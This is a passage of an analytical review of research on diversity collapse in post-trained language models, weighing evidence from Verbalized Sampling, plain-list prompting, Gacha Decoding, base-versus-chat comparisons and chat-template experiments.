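If several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and only the power matters. Suppose three equally good jokes have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the base model. If α equals β, γ is 2, so the shares are squared to 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divided by their sum to give about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The effective number of jokes falls from 2.8 to 2.3. With a γ of 5, the most likely joke would have a 92% share. The calculation is the same as for a low sampling temperature, but applies to whole responses rather than single tokens.

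To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for both correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same request with equal correctness ratings, the response to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. In four other preference datasets, one of them rated by GPT-4 rather than people, the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

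So raters do seem to favor text to which base models assign high probability. It is less clear whether this is a bias, because two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, completeness and organization. If clear writing is both more likely and more helpful, some of the measured α reflects real quality and belongs in u.

The estimate also doesn't show how strong the sharpening is. It comes from the *average* log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the entire response, which is a sum over its tokens. For responses of L tokens, a weight of α on the average equals a weight of α/L on the sum, so γ becomes 1 + α/(βL). If β is 0.1, for example, putting the estimated α of 0.57 straight into the formula gives a γ of 6.7, which would raise the leading joke from 50% to 97%. For responses of 200 tokens, the corrected γ is about 1.03, which would raise it only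 to 50.5%. The measured preference may therefore be real but far too weak to cause collapse by itself.

A direct test would be to train one model on ratings corrected for typicality and another on the original ratings, then compare the variety of their outputs. Zhang and colleagues leave such corrections to future work.

### Favorites that were rare to begin with

Sharpening makes common answers more common, so it is hard to see how it could put a lighthouse in half of all generated stories when the word is so rare in the fiction used for training.

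One could reply that the formula depends on how likely a response is *given the request*, which word counts don't measure. Few passages on the web follow the words "Write a story," and a base model might continue that phrase with a lighthouse much more often than it mentions lighthouses elsewhere. The base model that Fortier and colleagues tested seems to do this with the river metaphor.

The formula may also favor ideas with predictable wording. Suppose 60% of a base model's jokes express one idea in 60 different wordings, each with a 1% share, and the other 40% express a second idea in four wordings with 10% each. With a γ of 2, the squared shares add up to 0.006 for the first idea and 0.04 for the second, so the second idea's share rises from 40% to 87%. Old puns with a fixed wording might benefit. Lighthouse stories would benefit only if their wording were unusually predictable, and Hamilton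 and Mimno's word counts can't show whether it is.

Neither reply works well for "serendipity," the word Parikh's models often chose when asked to pick any word. When one-word answers are of equal quality, sharpening can't change which is more likely. If one word is half as likely as another in the base model, squaring the probabilities makes it a quarter as likely. Yet in Olmo, "serendipity" appeared only after supervised fine-tuning, which uses no ratings, and then became less common during preference training. So at least some favorites must come from something other than raters' taste for typical text.

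### Asking for a distribution

In most of the experiments, the model is prompted for five responses, each with an estimated probability between 0 and 1 "relative to the full distribution." A ready-made version of the prompt also includes an instruction to sample at random, either from the full distribution or from its tails, where every response should have a probability below 0.10. One variant has the model reason first, and another continues the conversation with requests for more responses.

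Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. For "Tell me a joke about coffee," that is one particular joke. For a request for five jokes, it is a list, and for a request for jokes with probabilities, it is a distribution, which could resemble the one the base model learned. In their ICML abstract, they explain more simply that asking for a distribution relieves the pressure to produce a single typical answer.

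The paper supports this claim with a proof that assumes total collapse, meaning the model always gives the same response to the same prompt. Given a fixed list of k jokes, the software picks each joke with probability 1/k if it chooses uniformly at random, or with the joke's stated probability if it follows those instead. The result matches the base model exactly if the list includes every possible response and every stated probability is correct. If each stated probability is off by at most some amount, each response's chance of being picked is off by at most the same amount.

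This proves that a model could write out the base distribution, but not that any model does. Five jokes are only a small fraction of the possible ones. The assumption of total collapse is also awkward, because a model that always gave its most likely response would give every user the same five jokes with the same probabilities.

In the experiments on poems, stories and jokes, the researchers also scored every response rather than using the stated probabilities to choose among them. Asking for a percentage, a confidence score or a perplexity (for which a *lower* number means more likely) worked about as well as asking for a probability. A model's true probability of writing any particular poem is tiny, so nearly every poem satisfies a limit of 0.10. Lowering the limit still increased diversity, probably because the number serves as a hint about how unusual the responses should be.

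### The gains, and how much a plain list achieves

The researchers used a direct prompt to ask for a joke about cars five times and got the same pun about a fork in the road each time. Five requests for a joke about drinking produced five versions of the same pun about atoms. With Verbalized Sampling, the jokes about cars included a Jedi's Toy-Yoda and a sheep's Lamb-orghini.

In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and collected 30 responses per prompt with each method. They tested leading models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They report that Verbalized Sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting. They also tested a plain request for five responses without probabilities. The next table shows averages calculated from their results for individual models, and human ratings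 from a separate test on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Measure | Direct | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Embedding diversity (%) | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems | Human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | Embedding diversity (%) | 22.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories | Human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | Embedding diversity (%) | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
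| Jokes | Human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Most of the gain on the embedding measure came from asking for several responses at once. The plain list achieved about 66% of the improvement for poems, 59% for stories and 85% for jokes. It also accounted for 1.10 of the 1.18 points gained in people's ratings of the jokes.

People's ratings of stories are the best evidence that the probabilities matter. They judged plots from plain lists to be hardly more varied than plots from direct prompting, and almost all the improvement came with Verbalized Sampling. But these ratings conflict with the embedding results. The rated stories came from DeepSeek-R1, and plain lists achieved 70% of that model's improvement on the embedding test, though that test used different prompts.

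But the human test was small. Each score comes from ten topics with three pairs of responses each, all from one model. For eight of the ten topics, only one person rated each pair, and each person saw only one method. Twelve people did these ratings, so four people determined most of each method's score, and a difference of 0.3 could partly reflect differences between raters. Raters judged the poems on rhythm and imagery rather than ideas. The prompts also specified different output formats, a simple list of texts in one and a structured record of texts and numbers in the other.

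Two tests with clearer right answers show the same pattern as the jokes. One used 40 questions such as "Name a US state," each with at least 20 correct answers, and collected 100 responses per method. Direct prompting produced 10% of the correct answers on average, asking for another answer in the same conversation 51%, the plain list 64% and Verbalized Sampling 67%. In the other test, models simulated 600 rolls of a six-sided die. The KL divergence from a fair die fell from 0.926 to 0.058 with a plain list and to 0.027 with Verbalized Sampling.

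Asking for several responses at once lowered the average quality score for stories, as graded by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 59.7 to 56.9 with a list and to 56.5 with Verbalized Sampling. The variant in which the model reasons first avoided this drop in some models.

The paper also reports an "emergent trend" in which larger models benefit 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones. It compares GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with their smaller versions, and the trend holds for poems but not for stories or jokes. On stories, with the standard prompt, GPT-4.1 gained 10.2 points and GPT-4.1 Mini gained 10.4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 11.2 and the smaller Flash gained 12.4. Both smaller models also gained slightly more on jokes.

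### What the state probabilities show

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the probabilities models state match what they learned from text. They asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet for every US state with its probability, averaged ten answers, and compared the result with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence, where lower means a closer match, was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Claude. A complete list without probabilities, which gives every state an equal share, scored 0.44. Direct prompting scored about 15 and 16, but their size probably depends on how the calculation handles states that never came up.

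The models evidently encode which states people write about most, but that isn't the same as recovering the base model's answers. How often a name appears on the web doesn't show how often a base model would give it when asked for a state, and a search for "Washington" or "Georgia" also finds mentions of a capital city, a president and a country. RedPajama is also only a stand-in for the two models' unpublished training data. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept on a simple task. It supports the idea that chat models retain information about rare answers, which their ability to list airports and describe human behavior had already suggested.

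### Would the next user get different jokes?

The joke test asked for five jokes in each of six calls, so it could have shown how many jokes recurred across calls. The paper doesn't report that number. It gives one score for all 30 jokes, and that score changes surprisingly little when jokes repeat between calls.

Suppose all six calls return the same five jokes. The 30 responses make 435 pairs, and only 75 of them contain the same joke twice. If every pair of different jokes is equally far apart, the score is only 17% lower than it would be for 30 different jokes. The score can therefore be high even if every user gets the same list. The coverage test has the same problem.

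The human ratings don't settle the matter. The two responses in each pair shared a topic, a model and a method, but the paper doesn't say whether they also came from the same call, which is impossible for direct prompting. If the researchers took the other methods' pairs from a single list, they compared independent answers with answers the model had written to differ from one another.

The best evidence about separate conversations comes from another task, in which models played people whom a persuader asks to donate some of a two-dollar payment to Save the Children. At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies and the software picked one, so each of the 200 simulated conversations ended in one donation. The researchers compared these donations with those of real people using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, where 0 means identical.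 It averaged 0.39 with direct prompting, 0.29 with a plain list and 0.20 with the better version of Verbalized Sampling.

In this case the variety carried over from one conversation to the next. Part of it came from the software picking a reply at random, which gives varied answers even if the model writes the same varied list every time. In the better version, the software ignored the stated probabilities and gave every reply an equal chance. Choosing among five replies according to their probabilities gave 0.25, although the two versions also differed in how many replies the model wrote. Predictions for individual people hardly improved, with an average error of 0.65 for direct prompting and 0.63 for the better version.

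### Later comparisons with a plain list

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested the role of the probabilities more directly. They asked Llama 8B and GPT-4o to list all possible answers, with and without a probability for each. They tried both versions in the user's message and in the system prompt, where they adapted the wording of Verbalized Sampling.

Their score, *diversity coverage*, is the total quality of all the different answers divided by the maximum possible total, which a model would reach if every answer were different and perfect. For open-ended questions, they used NoveltyBench's prompts, classifier and reward model. The next table shows the scores as percentages, for 50 answers to questions with a fixed set of correct answers and 200 answers to open-ended ones.

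| Request | Fixed, Llama 8B | Fixed, GPT-4o | Open-ended, Llama 8B | Open-ended, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List in user's message | 88.6 | 89.8 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| The same with probabilities | 89.8 | 84.3 | 23.8 | 19.6 |
| List in system prompt | 72.0 | 68.1 | 24.6 | 16.9 |
| The same with probabilities | 79.2 | 68.6 | 25.5 | 17.5 |

Adding probabilities helped slightly in most of the system prompt comparisons and hurt in most of the others. For GPT-4o, moving the request from the system prompt to the user's message made a much larger difference than adding probabilities. Liu and colleagues concluded that Verbalized Sampling does about as well as a plain list, "if not worse," and left it out of their main experiments. Both models were old by 2026, and a request for *all* answers may leave less room for improvement than a request for five. Even so, the results contradict the original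 paper's claim that stating probabilities is the key to greater diversity.

They also found that asking for longer lists increased variety but lowered quality. With a model chosen at random for each question, 50 answers to real user requests included an average of 13.7 different ones when each call asked for one answer, 18.3 when it asked for two and 27.8 when it asked for all 50. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 4.5 and then 3.7 on a scale of 1 to 10, and answers late in a list tended to be worse than early ones. On the handwritten prompts, the answers also became about two thirds shorter, so some of the added variety consists of brief answers that a user might not want.

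In the newest comparison, *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and several open models. They collected up to 512 responses per request and measured diversity only among responses that scored above 95% of the average quality of direct prompting, so poor responses couldn't raise a method's diversity score. Asking for a plain list of responses often beat every earlier method they tried, including Verbalized Sampling. They note that this differs from the original results and suggest that the difference arose because they tuned the length of the lists carefully and collected many more responses than earlier studies had.

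Collecting more responses matters because it exposes repetition between calls. As Geng and colleagues point out, a model can avoid repeating itself within a list, but the differences *between* lists still depend on the randomness of token sampling, which is the very thing that post-training reduces. Their own method leaves the choice to dice:

1. The model names the decisions that will shape a response, such as a story's setting and main character.
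2. It lists options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one.
3. It lists options for the next decision in light of that pick, and so on.
4. It writes several complete plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the response.

On open-ended chat requests with Claude Opus 4.8, 256 responses from this method were 7.1 times as diverse as 256 from direct prompting. About 55 of its responses were as diverse as 256 from plain lists, and about 12 were as diverse as 256 from Verbalized Sampling. For a request for a horror story about a Singapore apartment, it produced several stories in the second person, while all the other methods used only the third person.

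These figures use the *Vendi score*, which applies the effective-number formula to the similarities between embeddings. Like the effective rank, it can rise because of many small differences in wording, so a score 7.1 times as high may not mean 7.1 times as many ideas. For creative writing, Geng and colleagues scored eight features separately, including premise, setting and resolution. This is closer to measuring ideas, and their method still scored much higher.

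This is stronger evidence of suppressed capability than Verbalized Sampling provides. The dice contain no settings or characters, so the options come from the model, and the responses had to meet a quality standard. But picking uniformly among listed options creates a new distribution, in which an unusual setting is as likely as an obvious one, rather than restoring the base model's distribution.

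### Two thirds of the base model's diversity

The claim that Verbalized Sampling restores diversity lost in post-training rests mainly on a test with Tulu 3, an open model family with published versions from each training stage. Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter versions continue poems and measured embedding diversity. The Llama 3.1 base model scored 45.4%. With direct prompting, diversity fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30% throughout post-training. After preference training, Verbalized Sampling retained 66.8% of the base model's score, compared with 23.8% for direct prompting.

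This large difference shows that the poems from direct prompting are much less varied than those the trained model can write. But the 66.8% comes from one task, one family of models and one embedding measure. It is also a ratio of two scores, so it doesn't measure what share of the base model's ideas came back. If the base model wrote about grief, harvests and trains while the chat model wrote about grief, galaxies and clocks, the two sets could have the same score with only one subject in common. Measuring that share would require labeling the ideas in both sets and counting how many of the base model's appear in the chat model's.

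The base model's score of 45.4% is also an uncertain target, because some of its poems may be broken or off-topic, and the paper reports no quality scores for this test. Verbalized Sampling may have recovered more than two thirds of the useful variety if such poems raised the base model's score, or less if the poems it produced differ mainly in style.

The same test raises a problem for the theory. Under direct prompting, diversity fell by 34.6 points in total, and 24.6 of those points (about 71%) were lost during supervised fine-tuning, before the model had learned from any preference ratings. The two stages are closer in relative terms, since supervised fine-tuning and preference training each roughly halved the score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning can reduce diversity for other reasons. A preference for typical text could still affect that stage indirectly,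 for example if people chose the example answers partly because they sounded familiar, but the formula doesn't describe this. On this test, the bias as the formula describes it explains at most the loss during preference training.

A prompt may also leave some of a model's variety unused. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tests chat models after restoring some of their layers to their state before post-training. The researchers gave the original and altered models the same Verbalized Sampling prompt and collected 128 answers per question, four per call. In all three model families, the altered models gave the most diverse answers while remaining highly accurate. With the original models, the prompt therefore missed some correct answers that a small change to the weights could make more likely.

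## Comparing chat models with the base models they came from

To show that post-training removed variety, researchers have to measure how much the base model had. Most of the evidence so far comes from chat models alone, so it can't rule out that their base models were just as repetitive. Comparing a chat model with its own base model can test this. The two share an architecture and pretraining data, so any difference between them must come from post-training or from how researchers ran the comparison.

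Comparing a chat model with its base model can easily give a distorted result. A base model doesn't reliably answer requests, so researchers usually give it the beginning of a text to continue, which means the two models get different prompts. Errors in the base model's output can also be mistaken for variety.

### Random numbers and simple games

Random numbers mostly avoid the problem of mistakes, because every valid number is as good as any other. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked five models for a random integer from 0 to 10: the Llama 3.1 base model and four chat models made from it. One chat model was Meta's own, and the other three were versions of Tulu 3 from different training stages. They sampled each model until it had given 1,500 valid answers.

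The chat models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model's. Meta's chat model answered 7 most of the time. The base model's most common answer was also 7, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing tendency.

When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the totals evened out, and three of the 70-billion-parameter chat models came closer to an even spread than the base model by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain no repeats only about once in 650 tries, yet every chat model produced this result more often than any other. The base model most often had three repeats, as a random generator would. Avoiding repeats is a fault in a random sequence but useful in a list of story ideas, which may partly explain why lists work so well.

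West and Potts also had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors, and a version of hide-and-seek, against a program that read their probabilities before each move. The scores below are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
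| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu 3, preference training | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu 3, all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

This test is harsh because no human opponent can read a model's probabilities, but it clearly shows that the chat models became more predictable and that supervised fine-tuning and preference training both contributed. In a small contest with human judges, the base models also wrote the most original poems, while the chat models seemed to lose originality as they gained pleasantness. However, judging the originality of a single poem doesn't measure how much a large set of poems varies.

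Post-training did reduce diversity here, but it may not have destroyed the capacity for it, since Misaki and Akiba's random string restored nearly even choices in other chat models without changing their weights.

### Stories from eight pairs of models

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* uses the same design for stories, with four sizes of Qwen2.5 and four of Llama 3, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. The chat models received an instruction to begin every story with "Once upon a time," while the base models continued from those words.

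Another language model then described each story with one word for each of eight attributes: a summary, the main character's name, the location, the genre, the narrative structure, the cultural context, the style of world-building and the dominant imagery. The score is the entropy of these labels, averaged over the eight attributes. The researchers tried three ways of prompting the chat models:

- a direct request for one story
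- a request to brainstorm ideas first and then write a story from them
- a request for 2, 8 or 32 stories in one conversation, with an instruction to make them different

When asked directly for a story, the chat models wrote much less varied stories than the base models. Larger base models were more varied than smaller ones, but larger chat models were generally less varied, as NoveltyBench had found earlier for some model families. Brainstorming raised the chat models' entropy, and asking for several stories raised it more, but it stayed below that of the base models. Entropy still fell as chat models got larger, except that Llama's score stayed roughly constant across sizes when the models wrote several stories at once.

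This is a better test of lists than the average distances in the Verbalized Sampling paper, because the researchers pooled the stories from all the conversations before they calculated the entropy. If every conversation had produced the same 32 stories, the entropy could not have exceeded that of 32 equally common labels, however many conversations they ran.

Some obvious requests for variety leave a large gap, at least by this measure. But testing three recipes isn't enough to support the paper's conclusion that the results rule out a collapse that "would disappear with the right prompting recipe".

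The measure may also favor the base models. One of the eight attributes is the character's name, so a new name raises the score even if the plot stays the same. The labeler must assign a genre and a location to a text that begins as a fairy tale and turns into something else, and the researchers describe many base outputs as poor or off topic. Labels like these probably don't explain the whole gap, but nobody has shown how much of it would remain in a comparison of only good stories.

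### Which stage of training narrows the output

A chat model usually goes through several rounds of training, and comparing only the first model with the last can't show which round mattered. So Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 published versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, mathematics and fiction. They collected 16 outputs per prompt.

The versions belong to three lines. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, while the third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much of the base model's embedding diversity each stage removed or restored.

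| Line and task | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| RL-Zero, all tasks | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On stories, supervised fine-tuning accounts for about nine tenths of the loss of diversity in the Think line and almost four fifths in the Instruct line. As with the Tulu 3 poems, most of the loss came before the models had learned from any ratings, although the Think line learned from answers written by two other post-trained models.

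Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to their data, since Think's examples came from two teacher models and Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. This is plausible, but the two models weren't trained independently. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the −38 in the table is a fall of 62 points followed by a recovery of 24.

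The partial recovery of diversity after retraining is evidence against irreversible loss. On summaries of Reddit posts, embedding diversity fell from 0.353 in the base model to 0.168 after Think's supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 0.268 after Instruct's. The summaries also improved, with their win rate against a reference summary rising from 32% to 72%. But Instruct's fine-tuning used more than two million new examples, which may have taught the model new variety instead of uncovering variety it still had. On stories, the same retraining recovered only about an eighth of the diversity the model had lost.

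RL-Zero kept about 100% of the base model's diversity on stories, but a judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. RL-Zero seems to have kept the variety by hardly changing how the model wrote fiction.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* gives stronger evidence, from a controlled experiment, that narrow examples cause narrow outputs. The researchers fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models, each on about 200,000 short stories, and changed only the number of topics the stories covered (5, 14 or 48). With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, models trained on a wider range of topics also wrote stories on a wider range of topics. The experiment used no human ratings, so collapse can occur without raters preferring typical text. That preference may still contribute to collapse in commercial models, which learn from both examples and ratings.

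### When richer wording hides fewer ideas

The story task in the Olmo study is the clearest case of varied wording hiding a loss of diversity in meaning. The opening section gave the scores for the final Think model, whose lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Instruct model ended at almost the same scores, 0.79 and 0.20.

The rise in the lexical score may be partly due to the sampling temperature. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. At the recommended settings, the base model's lexical score on stories was 0.36 instead of 0.23. Base models tend to get stuck repeating phrases at low temperatures, which leaves fewer different word sequences in the text. Part of the chat model's gain could therefore come from avoiding this repetition, not from a richer style.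 The temperature doesn't explain the fall in the embedding score, because the base model scored even higher at the recommended settings, 0.59 compared with 0.54.

### Is the base model's variety worth having?

Some of the base models' variety may come from bad outputs. In the Olmo study, a judge preferred stories from the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. If half of a base model's outputs aren't really stories, losing the variety they add does no harm.

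Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured embedding diversity among all the outputs and again among only the correct ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, diversity among all outputs fell by 0.121, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. Among correct answers, it fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. So about 70% of the drop remains when wrong answers are left out, and the other 30% reflects the removal of mistakes.

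The next table compares the shares stated in the paper with shares calculated the same way from its published scores for the final Think and Instruct models.

| Task | Narrowing among correct answers, as stated | Recalculated for the final models |
|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% | 91% to 95% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57% to 64% | 60% to 71% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% | 62% to 65% |
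| Programming problems (HumanEval) | under 10% | about 10% (Instruct only) |

The MBPP figures differ too much for rounding to explain. The paper may have swapped the two shares, since removing mistakes accounts for 38% of the drop in the Instruct model. On HumanEval, the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts, while the chat models solved nearly all of them. The base model's correct answers therefore come from about 23 problems at most, so the low HumanEval figure is weak evidence that post-training mostly removed errors from code.

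In general, the split shows that the quality objection is partly right but can't be the whole explanation. The measure is an embedding score, so narrowing among correct answers could still mean more uniform layout rather than fewer methods. Stories can't be split this way, because no program can decide which ones are correct.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, include quality in their diversity score. They wrote 108 programming tasks that describe a function's input but not what the function should do, so almost any working program is acceptable. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input and returned something, and two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs. Comparing outputs ignores differences in variable names and layout, and it doesn't require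 another model to judge whether two programs differ.

By this score, models with preference training or reinforcement learning were more diverse than base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning. The same was true of stories written from 100 prompts, although the base models' stories were far more varied before accounting for quality. Shypula and colleagues conclude that preference-tuned models can be the better choice when a user needs outputs that are both varied and good.

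The result depends heavily on how the score combines the two. For stories, the score for a pair is

d = q₁ × q₂ × (1 − s)

where q₁ and q₂ are the stories' quality and s is their similarity, all between 0 and 1. Suppose two base stories have a quality of 0.4 each and a similarity of 0.2. They score 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128. Two chat stories with a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6 score 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.256. The chat stories are half as different from each other but score twice as high. That may suit a user who will read only two stories, but it can't tell us whether the chat model has fewer plots.

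Another problem with the paper's pairwise score for programs is that it counts a valid program and one that crashes as different. If 16 of the 32 programs crashed and the other 16 all did the same thing, the score would be about 0.52 out of 1, although the model produced only one working idea.

Shypula and colleagues found that, among valid programs, those from preference-tuned models were more alike than those from models with supervised fine-tuning alone. The preference-tuned models still had a higher overall score because far more of their programs worked. A user who takes 32 programs may therefore get more usable ideas from a preference-tuned model. The published comparison of valid programs leaves out the base models, so it doesn't show whether their few working programs were the most varied.

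### One answer that covers several

Another version of the objection is that chat models put the other ideas into a single answer rather than dropping them. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, such as who the greatest woman in history is. On the contested questions, the chat model's answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model, and its answers to the same question had many more words in common.

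The base model usually answered yes or no, and its answers to the same question often disagreed. The chat model presented both sides nearly every time. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from *distributional pluralism*, where different answers express different views, to *Overton pluralism*, where one answer covers the range of reasonable views. If we measured diversity by counting stances, the chat model would appear to have collapsed, even though each reader now learns about both sides.

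Lake and colleagues also looked for useful information that the chat model had left out. For each chat answer, they drew five base answers and had GPT-4 rate how helpful each one was and how much of it the chat answer already covered. The helpful base answers tended to contain little that was new, so they found little evidence that post-training had suppressed useful information on these questions.

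This explanation works well for advice and contested questions but poorly for fiction. An answer about a political dispute can give both sides, but a story about a lighthouse keeper can't also be the one about a bus breaking down. Five base answers per question would also miss most rare ideas. Lake and colleagues note that they tested only small models and two sets of questions, and relied on word overlap and GPT-4's judgments.

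Their data also suggests that good answers can be somewhat less uniform than the chat model's. They gave the base model a prompt with a few example answers, which made it behave more like an assistant without further training. On the contested questions, its helpfulness rose from 2.21 to 4.00 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 4.78 for the chat model. Word overlap between its answers rose from 0.17 to 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the chat model. The prompt therefore produced about 70% of the chat model's gain in helpfulness with about a third of its increase in overlap. Length could explain some of this, since the chat model's answers were twice as long, but the results don't suggest that each gain in quality requires a fixed loss of variety.

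With more detailed hints, the base model could produce answers about as similar to the chat model's answers as those were to one another. So the base model could already give the chat model's usual answers. The experiment doesn't test whether a chat model can still give the base model's other answers, so it doesn't show whether that variety was lost or only suppressed.

### "Cannot be addressed at inference time alone"

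The conclusion that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone" is based on the test mentioned in the opening section. Karouzos and colleagues turned off the Think models' written reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, and they report that diversity didn't recover on any task or at any stage. Their own scores for the final Think model don't match that report. In this table, diversity is the embedding score, and the win rates come from a language model that compared summaries with reference summaries and stories with the base model's.

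| Task | Base, diversity | Think, diversity | Think without reasoning, diversity | Think win rate, with and without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% and 13% |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% and 50% |
| XSum news summaries | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% and 74% |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 | 97% and 93% |

On Reddit summaries, 84% of the lost diversity came back, and on CNN/Daily Mail, 69% did. These large recoveries contradict the claim as stated, but they are poor evidence of suppressed ability because the summaries got so much worse. The Reddit summaries did worse than even the base model's, which won 26% of their comparisons. On stories, only about 13% of the diversity gap closed, but the win rate hardly fell.

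The larger problem is that nobody would turn off a model's reasoning to get more ideas. The study didn't ask for several answers or a different one, supply a random string, or raise the chat models' temperature above 0.6. Other studies have found that each of these methods increased diversity in other models. With Verbalized Sampling, Tulu 3 kept about two thirds of its base model's embedding diversity on poems.

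It is also unclear how much variety the stories lost. Karouzos and colleagues used another model to judge whether pairs of outputs imply or contradict each other. A score of 0 means that the outputs imply each other, 1 that they are unrelated, and anything higher that they tend to contradict each other. The base model's stories scored 1.16, the Think model's 1.12 and the Instruct model's 1.02. The researchers take this to mean that the chat models still write logically distinct narratives, which seems hard to reconcile with a drop of almost two thirds in embedding diversity.

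The contradiction score probably makes the stories look more varied than they are. It compares sentences by position, matching the third sentence of one story with the third sentence of another. In two stories with the same plot, one of those sentences might mention a cold bed and the other a coffee mug, and neither implies the other. We would expect such stories to score near 1. Neither this score nor the embedding score counts plots, so we can't tell from the study how many were left.

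The data supports a narrower conclusion that, on most of these tasks, turning off written reasoning doesn't restore variety without lowering quality. It is still unclear whether a better prompt would do so for these models.

### The same model without the chat format

If the weights are the problem, the same weights should produce narrow outputs however the prompt looks. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested this with the *chat template*, the hidden formatting that surrounds a user's message and marks who is speaking. They gave five chat models the same instructions with and without it, at a temperature of 1. Removing the template raised the diversity score in 41 of 45 comparisons. These are the embedding scores for two of the story tasks:

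| Model | Writing prompts, with and without template | Short everyday stories, with and without template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.33 and 0.42 | 0.19 and 0.38 |
| Tulu 3 8B (supervised only) | 0.52 and 0.62 | 0.39 and 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 and 0.43 | 0.18 and 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 and 0.48 | 0.21 and 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.36 and 0.46 | 0.26 and 0.37 |

When Yun and colleagues replaced the special markers with meaningless ones, or used just the plain words "user" and "assistant," the outputs were still less varied than with no format, so the special markers weren't the only cause. Anything that looks like a conversation seems to bring out the chat model's usual behavior.

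The paper also tests asking for creativity while keeping the template, this time with a smaller Llama model. On writing prompts, the score rose only from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 without the template. But results varied a lot by task. For news topics, the request increased variety almost as much as removing the template did, and for travel recommendations it increased variety more. Book recommendations became less varied. The paper's conclusion that such requests fall short is therefore fair for stories but too broad as a general rule.

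This is evidence for suppression, because the weights didn't change. It would be stronger if Yun and colleagues had checked the quality of the varied outputs. Without the template, a model may continue the user's instruction instead of answering it, which would raise an embedding-based diversity score. In a separate test of a model they had fine-tuned themselves, removing the template worsened answers to general questions and lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 39% to 24%. Removing the template may therefore bring back some of the base model's faults along with its variety.

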